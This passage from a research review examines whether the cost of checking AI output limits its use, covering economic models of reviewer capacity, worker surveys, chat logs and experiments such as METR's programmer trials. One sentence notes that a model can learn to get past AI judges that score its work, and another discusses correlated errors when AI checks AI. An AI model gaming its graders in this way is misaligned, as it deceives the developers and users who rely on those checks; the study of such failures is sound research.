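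In the simplest version of the equation, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and it fades at a constant rate. Its long-run level is that time divided by the rate of fading. If half of the routine work goes to AI and nobody practises more, experience eventually halves, and at an unchanged wage every check costs twice as much. The firm with a $1,000 budget could then no longer afford to check tasks with a delay of more than 10 days.

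Meanwhile, reviewers' corrections become training data for the systems they supervise. This lowers the cost to automate still more tasks, including the reviewers' own.

The size of the effect depends on some questionable assumptions. The model assumes that hours spent checking add nothing to experience, although the paper recommends training juniors by rotating them through supervised checking. The model also holds the time for checking and practice fixed while routine work shrinks, so the hours that AI frees go unused. If people spent half of those hours on simulated practice that taught them as much as real work, long-run experience would fall by a quarter instead of by half.

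Wages could reverse the result. In an extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience, so experienced reviewers cost more per check even though they work faster. If pay were proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5, halving everyone's experience would make a check about 29% cheaper. The missing junior loop would then raise costs only if the shortage of experienced people increased their pay enough to outweigh this saving. The paper mentions such a scarcity premium but does not model how wages respond.

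Gan's version adds a delay. People entering a field take years to become senior reviewers, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't affect the number of seniors until the smaller group reaches that stage. In Gan's illustrative scenario, 3.3% of seniors leave each year, so half of the eventual decline happens over about the next 21 years. If hiring fell permanently by 20% and it took ten years to become a senior, the number of seniors would be down by 10% after about 31 years.

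Any model in which juniors become seniors predicts such a decline in numbers. Gan's model differs by also predicting that each senior will be a worse judge, having had less practice. Data that end in 2025 cannot test this prediction.

Economists who have modelled the loss of junior work reach different conclusions about its cost:

- Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, find that automating junior tasks shifts earnings to later in life. Careers that require long experience become less attractive, and fewer people start them. Long-run output falls if the automation saves little money. Even so, the transition is efficient in the economist's sense that no policy could help some people without hurting others.
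- In the model that Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, develops, output rises at once, but some juniors lose their places with the best experts and learn from weaker ones. This can slow growth even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The juniors cannot buy back their places, because they have no savings, cannot borrow against future skill and cannot work for less than nothing. If AI instead lets the best experts take on more juniors, growth speeds up.
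- Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find that an economy where people can learn a lot on the job may settle into either of two stable states. Cheaper automation improves learning and welfare in the state where people already learn much, and leads to a "human-capital trap" in the other.

These models describe skilled workers in general, so their results apply to reviewers only if reviewing requires the same skills. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) addresses checking directly, arguing that reliable checking in high-stakes fields today may hide a shrinking supply of trained people, which would eventually raise the cost of each check.

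Some evidence suggests that junior jobs are disappearing, but the cause is disputed. Catalini and colleagues cite payroll data from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high AI exposure fell by 16% relative to other workers. Exposure is a prediction, based on task descriptions, of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Gan cites hiring data from Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI shrinks sharply, often to nothing measurable, once the analysis accounts for remote work.

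### How far the assumptions hold

Review capacity is less fixed than in these models. Firms can hire reviewers or move people from drafting to checking, and Gan found that the number of reviews at one large machine-learning conference kept pace as submissions grew rapidly. But extra people help only if they are qualified, and the number of reviews does not show how carefully reviewers read the submissions.

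AI could also do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues let firms use an AI checker wherever it costs less than a person, and its cost falls as computing power grows. But they argue that a checker built like the system it checks will miss the same mistakes, so they assume that alignment declines many times faster when AI does the checking. The size of this penalty is crucial, but they do not estimate it. If the two systems' mistakes were largely independent, AI checkers could greatly enlarge the safe zone. They also advise firms to check with models from different families, which implies that the penalty can be reduced.

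Part of the scarcity comes from how they define verification. When a check becomes mechanical, like a software test, they count it as part of doing the work rather than as verification. Human checking capacity in their production equation therefore covers only what machines cannot yet check, so it will look scarce no matter how many checks machines take over. Gan avoids this by counting mechanical checks as verification.

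The cost formula also treats waiting as labour. Suppose a task needs one day of review and its outcome becomes clear after a year, or 250 working days. For the reviewer with an experience of 10, the formula gives a cost of $12,500. But the day of review costs only $500, and if the firm has $10,000 tied up for the year at 8% interest, waiting adds $800. The total is $1,300 plus a charge for the risk. Catalini and colleagues reply that the firm is paying the reviewer to remain answerable for the outcome, not just to inspect the work. However, the price of that promise should depend on how large the loss could be, and the formula has no term for the size of the loss.

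For other tasks, the formula underestimates the cost. A reviewer can check a citation in a legal brief without waiting for later events, but the check still takes hours of reading.

The most pessimistic results depend on assuming that unchecked work is worthless. In the model, only checked agent work adds to output, so even perfectly aligned agents produce nothing of value unless someone checks their work. This conflicts with the arithmetic of a single task, where using a sufficiently reliable AI without checking saved time even after counting the losses from its errors. If unchecked work were worth 80% as much as checked work, the 100 units of agent work in the example above would contribute about 91 units before subtracting the damage, instead of 57.

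The assumption is more plausible where one hidden error can wipe out all earlier gains. The paper's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that looked highly successful until it collapsed.

### Predictions that data could contradict

The models predict the direction of these effects, and evidence could show that those predictions are wrong. Without measured values, the models cannot predict how large any of the effects will be.

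| Prediction | Made by | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than labour, even if checking is expensive | Catalini and colleagues | Among tasks that AI does equally well and cheaply, firms use it less where checking costs more |
| Firms check more when they bear more of the loss | Catalini and colleagues | For similar tasks, stricter liability does not lead to more checking |
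| A longer feedback delay makes checking more expensive | Catalini and colleagues | Checks of equal effort and risk cost the same whether the outcome takes a week or five years |
| Unchecked agent work adds nothing to useful output | Catalini and colleagues | Unchecked use produces net gains after counting losses to customers and the public |
| More output lowers the checked share if review capacity is fixed, but not where machines do the checking | Gan | The share falls just as much where checks are mechanical |
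| Less routine practice makes people worse reviewers | Catalini and colleagues; Gan | People who trained with AI catch as many errors as earlier groups did at the same career stage |

Testing the first prediction requires separate measures of capability and checking cost for the same tasks. To test the others, Gan calls for records of how much output needs checking and data that track people from their first jobs to their later performance as reviewers, neither of which ordinary employment statistics contain.

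## Surveys and usage logs: does AI use follow checkability or capability?

Surveys and usage logs now show which tasks people use AI for. To learn from them whether people use AI less when its work is hard to check, researchers would have to compare tasks that differ only in how hard the work is to check. Few such tasks exist, because AI tends to be good at tasks that are easy to check.

### Why AI is good at what is easy to check

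Developers improve language models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works only if the scoring is fast and reliable. A set of tests can score a program, but scoring a new diet would mean waiting years to see how people fared on it.

The diet is an example from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and lists five properties that make a task trainable in this way:

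- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. So there is plenty of evidence that AI masters checkable tasks, but much less about how it does on other tasks.

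The law concerns the developer's check, which can take much less effort than the user's. Wei points out that preparation makes checking easier. For example, anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem. Developers can prepare such aids for training, but users often lack them. Suppose a hospital has thousands of old scans and knows from later biopsies which patients had cancer. A developer can mark a model's readings of those scans in seconds, but a doctor who uses the model on a new patient has no biopsy result to compare with the reading. In software the two checks are often the same, because users can run tests too. Tasks like reading the scan, where only the developer's check is easy, would be the best test of the checking thesis.

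Developers can now train AI on some work without a single right answer, such as a memo or a business plan, even though Wei's first property seems to rule it out. They write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and an AI judge marks each attempt against it. For a legal memo, the criteria might include whether it names the filing deadline and answers the other side's main argument. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) account for such methods when they estimate which work can be trained with reinforcement learning. They consider a subjective task trainable once someone can break it down into checkable criteria.

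If rubrics work well, they weaken the link between capability and ease of checking, because a model could become good at writing memos that a lawyer still has to read in full. How well rubrics work depends on the AI judge, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* counts AI judges among the checkers that a model can learn to get past.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model rate nearly 18,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. Tasks that need a human body, 44% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how objectively someone can verify the result, and the researchers converted the average to an index from 0 to 100. Verification averaged 5.2, lower than every other property except how varied the task is. The eight ratings are so closely correlated that a single factor accounts for 69% of their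 variation. Tasks that are easy to verify also tend to give quick feedback and to be easy to simulate on a computer. The model rated all eight properties of a task at once, which may have made the ratings more alike than they should be. Either way, it would be hard to isolate the effect of verification with these data.

Such overlap can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people choose where to use AI purely by capability. Across tasks, adoption has a correlation of 0.6 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.8 with ease of checking. Adoption will then have a correlation of 0.48 with ease of checking, even though no user considered checking. Comparing tasks that AI does equally well would remove the false signal, but this requires a good measure of capability. Researchers usually substitute exposure scores, which are unstable. When Yin and colleagues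 repeated one well-known scoring exercise with three different language models, the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels.

### What American workers use AI for

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of AI use at work, covering nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks according to O\*NET. They marked the tasks they did in their own job, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

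By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used it. The highest adoption rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Wei uses a working website as an example of something any layperson can check quickly, but the adoption rate for designing websites or web applications was 55%, so quick checking is evidently not enough to make everyone use AI.

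Bick and colleagues then compared adoption with exposure scores that other researchers had published. The scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. One score, designed in 2018 for earlier forms of machine learning, explains less than 1% across occupations.

The effort of checking AI output might explain some of the rest, but so might errors in the scores and chance. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, a measured adoption rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The following rates come from the paper's lists of the largest gaps between actual use and the use predicted by one of the exposure scores, so chance has probably exaggerated some of those gaps.

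| Occupation or task | Actual use of AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
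| Researching laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% | 27.8% |
| Developing business or marketing plans | 52.1% | 27.8% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than expected given their exposure. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills and less incentive to try AI, and that their employers may restrict the use of confidential data. For medical tasks, they point to regulation, privacy and liability. They also suggest that responsibility or liability may limit AI use in work that involves care or safety. This fits the checking thesis to some extent, because liability raises the loss from an error that nobody catches. But the survey doesn't measure liability, so the suggestion is an interpretation of which tasks appear on the list.

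Checkability alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in the table. A typed record can be checked quickly and objectively, while a marketing plan may take a year to succeed or fail. Yet the planners use AI about twice as much as the data entry keyers. The contrast is sharper in Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of trainable work, which ranks data entry keyers first among 894 occupations, with 76 points out of 100. Insurance claims clerks are also in the top ten, while chief executives score below the median.

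This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the survey counts workers as users if they use AI for any part of their job, so a chief executive who only drafts emails with it counts the same as one who plans strategy with it. Second, a check can be objective without being quick compared with the task. Checking a typed record means reading the source again, which may take a good part of the time needed to type it. Neither paper measures the time to check relative to the time to do the work by hand, which is what matters for a single task.

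Two of the other rows bear more directly on the thesis. Half of those who research the law use AI for it, although someone has to read the cases it finds. The survey did not cover whether they do that reading and still save time, or skip it. Fewer than one in twelve of the people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do so. In the models of the whole economy, the shortage of reviewers becomes less severe if AI takes over part of their work, but this had hardly begun among the people surveyed.

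### People differ more than tasks do

The task a worker is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether that worker uses AI for it. The task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything they do, while others doing the same work don't use it at all.

Any property of a task that is the same for everyone can explain no more than the 11%, and that includes the effort of checking if it doesn't vary between people. This limit applies to predicting one person's yes-or-no choice, which is always hard. A task's properties could still explain much more of the difference between average adoption rates. The effort of checking also varies between people, since an experienced accountant can spot a wrong figure faster than a trainee can.

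Part of the difference between people seems to come from experience with AI. Among current users, those who had used it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than those who started later. Bick and colleagues also estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in a worker's use of AI for other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. To separate this effect from enthusiasm for AI, they looked at workers whose other tasks are ones most people use AI for. The estimate assumes that enthusiasts don't choose jobs with such tasks, but the finding supports habit as a rival to the checking thesis. The two explanations may also be related. Bick and colleagues think people learn AI's strengths and limitations by using it, and someone who knows where it tends to fail can check its work faster.

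### What chat logs leave out

AI companies can study use without surveys by sorting conversations into O\*NET tasks. Anthropic publishes such data for its Claude models as the Anthropic Economic Index, and OpenAI and Microsoft have released similar figures. Bick and colleagues argue that these figures are a poor guide to adoption. A task's share of all chats depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose two tasks are equally common. If 40% of people use AI for the first and need one chat each time, while 20% use it for the second and need four, the second task will produce twice as many chats despite having half the adoption rate.

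Counting messages probably overstates how much AI is used for work that is quick to check. A programmer can run code, see it fail and ask again, sending ten messages in an hour, while a lawyer may ask once and spend the hour reading the cases in the answer. OpenAI's data, which count single messages, would then make coding look ten times as common as legal work. Anthropic reduces the problem by counting whole conversations.

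Classification also causes problems because a program that sorts chats usually lacks the user's occupation and tends to assign tasks with generic names. It put 15% of ChatGPT messages under editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. In most other jobs, editing is part of a larger task such as preparing a report. In the March 2025 Claude data that Bick and colleagues used, designing computer systems or applications made up 16.7% of use, compared with 2.0% in the survey. The survey's task shares had a correlation of only 0.34 with Anthropic's, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' figures agreed hardly any better with each other.

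*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) is the most direct attempt to explain the usage logs by the nature of the tasks. It used Anthropic's data on four million conversations and had a language model rate each task on 35 traits. Tasks that required creativity and complex thinking and involved little routine attracted the most use, and 5% of the tasks accounted for 59% of all conversations. If people mainly chose tasks with simple, objective checks, routine work should have attracted more use. But software development is both complex and easy to test, and it makes up a large part of Claude's use, so the same result could arise if ease of checking strongly influenced which tasks people chose. The 35 traits include the consequences of errors and the need for supervision, but not the effort needed to check an output.

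A later release, from March 2026, allows a comparison with capability. Gan had a language model judge which tasks current AI could do to a professional standard. These scores have a correlation of 0.60 with Claude use across all occupations and 0.48 across white-collar ones, so capability by this measure explains about 36% and 23% of the variation in use, respectively. The difference between office and manual work probably accounts for much of the correlation across all occupations. As with the survey, many factors besides checking could explain the remaining variation.

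### Where people build agents

Starting a chat takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that the user trusts AI with a task. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for stronger evidence in the instruction files that people write for AI agents. Each file describes a job and the steps for doing it, and many programmers publish theirs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 of these files and measured how closely their wording resembled each O\*NET task.

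The resulting index is highest for computer programmers and lowest for oral surgeons. It correlates at 0.56 with Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of trainable work, 0.47 with an exposure score and only 0.26 with Claude use. Lee and colleagues conclude that people make the effort to build an agent only where AI can do the work reliably, but will chat with AI about anything.

The same correlations fit the checking thesis equally well. The index that Lee and colleagues treat as a measure of capability includes verification among its eight properties. People may build agents for tasks that AI does well or for tasks whose results are easy to check, and these are largely the same tasks. Easy checking would plausibly matter more for an agent that runs many steps without supervision than for a chat.

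Lee and colleagues also found that the index rises with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. They suggest that highly trained professionals either can't put their work into instructions or choose not to, since they have reasons to control how others codify it. The cost of review could be a third reason, because checking an agent's work in these fields takes a highly paid expert's time. The data can't separate these explanations.

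The index also measures only the similarity of two texts, not how often anyone runs the agents. GitHub contributors are mostly technical, and an occupation can score high because its task descriptions read like software documentation. A second collection of about 53,000 files from another marketplace gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on GitHub alone.

### Producing work and judging it

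Gan's paper, the source of the review capacity equation described earlier, approaches the question through employment. It divides work into execution (producing an output) and evaluation (judging whether an output is right). A language model scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements on this scale from 0 to 100. On a random sample of 200, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of four human raters. The raters differed from one another by 24 points on average, so where a task falls on the scale is often a matter of opinion.

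Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment has grown more slowly in white-collar occupations that consist mostly of execution than in other white-collar occupations. This would be expected if AI takes over execution while people keep the judging, but the pattern had already existed for at least a decade. An occupation with an execution share ten percentage points higher grew about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly in 2012–2016 and about 1.4 points more slowly in 2022–2025. The difference between the periods could be due to chance, although the data could have revealed only a large change.

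More detailed comparisons weaken the case further. The gap is mostly between broad groups, such as office support and health care, and within these groups it shrinks by about four-fifths and is no longer statistically significant. Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different degrees before 2022, and found only weak signs that execution-heavy jobs did worse in the industries with more AI. The clearest sign, for 2022–2025, disappeared once the analysis controlled for the use of other software, and an effect of similar size had also appeared in 2016–2019.

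From 2022 to 2025, employment growth was 11.5 points lower in occupations with both a lot of execution and heavy Claude use than in occupations with little of either. But the statistical test did not show that the two factors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A separate test found no larger fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy jobs, but it covered only people already in the labour force and could not detect a fall in hiring.

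These null results are not evidence against the checking thesis, because the outcome is employment, not AI use, and AI could spread through an occupation without changing how many people work in it. The execution score also doesn't measure the cost of checking. Programmers and floral designers both produce things, but a machine can test only the programmers' work.

One part of the paper looks at checking itself. At the machine-learning conference where reviews kept pace with submissions, the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence also fell slightly, mostly by 2023. Gan then compared papers whose claims rest on proofs with papers whose claims a machine could in principle check by rerunning code. If mechanical checks had relieved the pressure, review scores should have kept predicting later citations better for the second group. Gan found no such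 difference, since human reviewers read both kinds of paper even when a machine could have checked the claims.

### The missing test

No study found so far regresses AI adoption on a direct measure of verification cost, such as the minutes a qualified person needs to check an output, though a few come close.

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative survey of German employees. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in AI use across occupations. The researchers then built an index of where AI is profitable, comparing AI's productivity and the cost of using it with workers' productivity and pay, and this explained almost 60%. The cost of using AI presumably includes checking its output, but the researchers inferred that cost from adoption itself. A task that people could do with AI but don't will therefore appear to have a high cost, whatever the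 reason. The study shows that exposure leaves out something important, but it doesn't show that the missing factor is checking.

Seampoint rated verification cost, along with three other limits on safe deployment, for nearly 19,000 tasks covering 148 million US workers. It values the opportunity for AI at $3.24 trillion a year and considers about half of that straightforward to realise. These are estimates of where organisations could safely use AI. Comparing the ratings with actual adoption would be a useful next step.

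The best evidence that people consciously choose by checkability comes from *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers. They chose between AI and manual work based on whether they could check the result. They were more cautious than earlier research had suggested, because mistakes had more serious consequences for them. That research had suggested that beginners accept wrong answers because they know too little to question them. The study records what the developers said about their choices, and it covers a small part of the economy where checking is unusually easy. A junior lawyer who can't easily check an answer might also choose by checkability, or might accept the answer unchecked.

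Researchers could run a proper test by combining the adoption rates by occupation from the survey by Bick and colleagues with GDPval grading times, if OpenAI released those times for each of the 44 occupations. With only 44 data points, however, they could not distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.3 from chance.

Even a good regression could miss the effect if its only outcome is whether people use AI. As in the earlier example of the 400-minute task, when checking takes longer, people may go back to doing one task by hand but leave another to the AI without checking the output. Adoption falls only for the first task, although the added checking time changed the decision for both. A researcher would therefore have to separate tasks by how much harm an undetected error is likely to do. The survey would also need to ask what people did with the output, because workers count as users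 whether they read all of it or none.

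## Experiments on people working with AI: how much of the gain does checking consume?

Experiments assign people to work with or without AI at random, so differences between the groups come from the tool and not from who likes to use it. To bear on the checking thesis, an experiment should record errors as well as time, because anyone can work faster by checking less. Lijo proposes combining the two into one figure, the amount of time lost per missed error at which a tool stops being worth using. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo notes that studies of time savings have reported time and quality separately, but never this figure.

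### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They submitted 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

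Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

Checking caused part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, that is about 11 minutes, or a little over half of the extra time.

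The 9% probably understates the time spent checking. Becker and colleagues recorded testing and debugging as a separate activity, and some of that time must have gone into AI-written code. The trial also counted only the hours of the programmer who wrote each change. In these projects, another programmer usually reviews each pull request (a proposed change to the software), and that uncounted time could matter a great deal. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews took longer after firms adopted AI coding agents, which kept some of the programmers' gains from reaching the firms' output.

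Other causes of the slowdown had little to do with checking. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers already knew well and could do quickly by hand. The programmers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay for compatibility with older versions. By the earlier arithmetic, even a quick check might not have made AI worthwhile, because handwork was quick and the AI's capability was low.

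The programmers' mistaken beliefs are a problem for the first version of the thesis, in which people don't use AI when checking its work takes too long. They could ignore the AI on any task, but they used it on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The time spent checking can deter people only if they notice it. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, as a few of them reported.

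AI may have saved time on some tasks even though it slowed the programmers down on average. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on how Lijo averaged the tasks.

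### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, by which time many programmers had begun using AI agents that edit and test code. The trial had more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no gain in either group.

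METR regards these estimates as unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off more people.

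An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on 40 others, all of the same length. The true average saving is 23%. If programmers keep half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only about 16%.

This argument depends on programmers being able to tell where AI helps most, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis from March 2026, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people raises the estimate to about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR thinks its own estimates are probably a lower bound, but nobody knows how much larger the true gain is.

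The comparison with work done without AI has two other problems. Programmers often did something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long a task took, and some said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. The results also don't show how much time went into checking, so it isn't clear whether the programmers gained time because the AI's work needed less checking or because they checked it less.

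METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A timer can measure the main result, so the pilot shows how much a better model can help when checking takes little effort. A matching task whose result takes more effort to check would show whether the gain shrinks.

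### Support agents, law students and radiologists

In customer support, a suggested answer is usually short, and an experienced agent can judge it in seconds. The customer's response often shows within minutes whether the answer worked. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

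The contrast with METR's first trial fits the checking thesis, but differences in experience could explain it equally well. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. METR's programmers were all experts in their own projects, so they resembled the agents who gained least. The study also didn't measure how long agents spent judging suggestions, and the company didn't introduce the assistant at random.

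Legal work takes much longer to check, yet *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, also found large gains. Law students did six legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on documents it retrieves from a legal database. The researchers measured productivity by combining the quality of the work with the time it took. In five of the six tasks, AI raised productivity significantly, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent.

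The students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also handed in some invented material. Those who used Vincent handed in about as much invented material as students who worked without AI. Vincent supplies its sources, which makes checking easier and may have helped, but its output may also have contained less invented material to begin with. The trial can't separate these explanations. The students also had no client or judge to answer to, so they lost little if they missed an error. In practice, a firm might have to give up part of the gain to have a second person check the work.

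Radiologists in another experiment struggled to use AI predictions, even correct ones. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists X-rays to assess, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't on average. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image and could be misled by the same shadow.

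Here checking consumed the gain in a different way. The radiologists lost much of the benefit of correct predictions by overruling or discounting them, like the reviewer in the earlier arithmetic who rejects correct outputs. Agarwal, Moehring and their co-authors conclude that, unless training or better design corrects these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, and few to both.

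### When people accept wrong answers

The more familiar mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s, in research on pilots who followed faulty automated aids. Experiments on AI usually measure overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. If people detect every wrong answer they don't accept, overreliance is one minus the detection rate.

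According to Lijo's summary of an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, management consultants with AI were 25% faster on tasks the model handled well. On a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have known that it made mistakes but checked little because an error in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. Lijo points out that we can't tell from the published data which explanation is right.

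The reason people accept wrong answers matters for the checking thesis. If they accept them because checking isn't worth the effort, easier checks or higher stakes should make them check more, but easier checks will not help much if the cause is a fixed habit of mind.

Interviews suggest that people check AI's work less both by choice and through inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a qualitative study of people working with AI agents, participants checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. One asked an agent to write some code, checked a few functions and continued without reading the rest. Further checking seemed less worthwhile as the AI kept succeeding, which is sensible if success is good evidence of a low error rate. But some participants had also stopped paying attention without noticing, and one became more careful only after an AI cited an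 article that didn't exist.

### Changing how hard the check is

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the second explanation directly, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits in a maze was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

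The first experiment varied the size of the maze. People given only a suggestion had to solve the maze themselves to check it, and they accepted more wrong answers when the maze was larger. A highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones, which were easier to solve without it. This result alone doesn't isolate the effort of checking, because a larger maze is also harder to solve by hand.

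The second experiment kept the mazes and the AI's answers the same and changed only how hard the explanation was to check. One group saw the path drawn on the maze. The other got the same path as a list of written directions, such as "left" and "up", and had to trace it square by square. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. The written directions were no better than having no explanation.

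In a third experiment, the rest of the path turned blue once it crossed a wall, which made errors almost impossible to miss. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, and the colouring marked errors automatically, so the result is better evidence about mechanical checks than about human diligence. It still suggests that people don't follow a machine once they can see it is wrong.

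These experiments help explain why earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, or even increased it. In those studies, checking the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a meal from a photo might get a list of calories for each ingredient, which is about as hard to judge as the total. Mazes are unusual, however, because a wrong path has a visible flaw, while a false statement in a legal memo can look just like a true one.

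Later experiments with language models had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when answers came with sources, people accepted fewer wrong ones and made better use of correct ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review this experiment and 17 others, and report that explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

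The review also found that specific information works better than general warnings. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, but people found more errors when they knew in which situations the AI tended to fail. Knowing where errors are likely also shortens the check, which a general warning doesn't do because it makes people equally suspicious of everything.

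Only 6 of the 18 experiments examined verification, and even those often relied on indirect measures. Most recorded whether people followed the AI's advice. A person who rejected a wrong answer might have looked up the facts or just guessed that the AI was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open a source.

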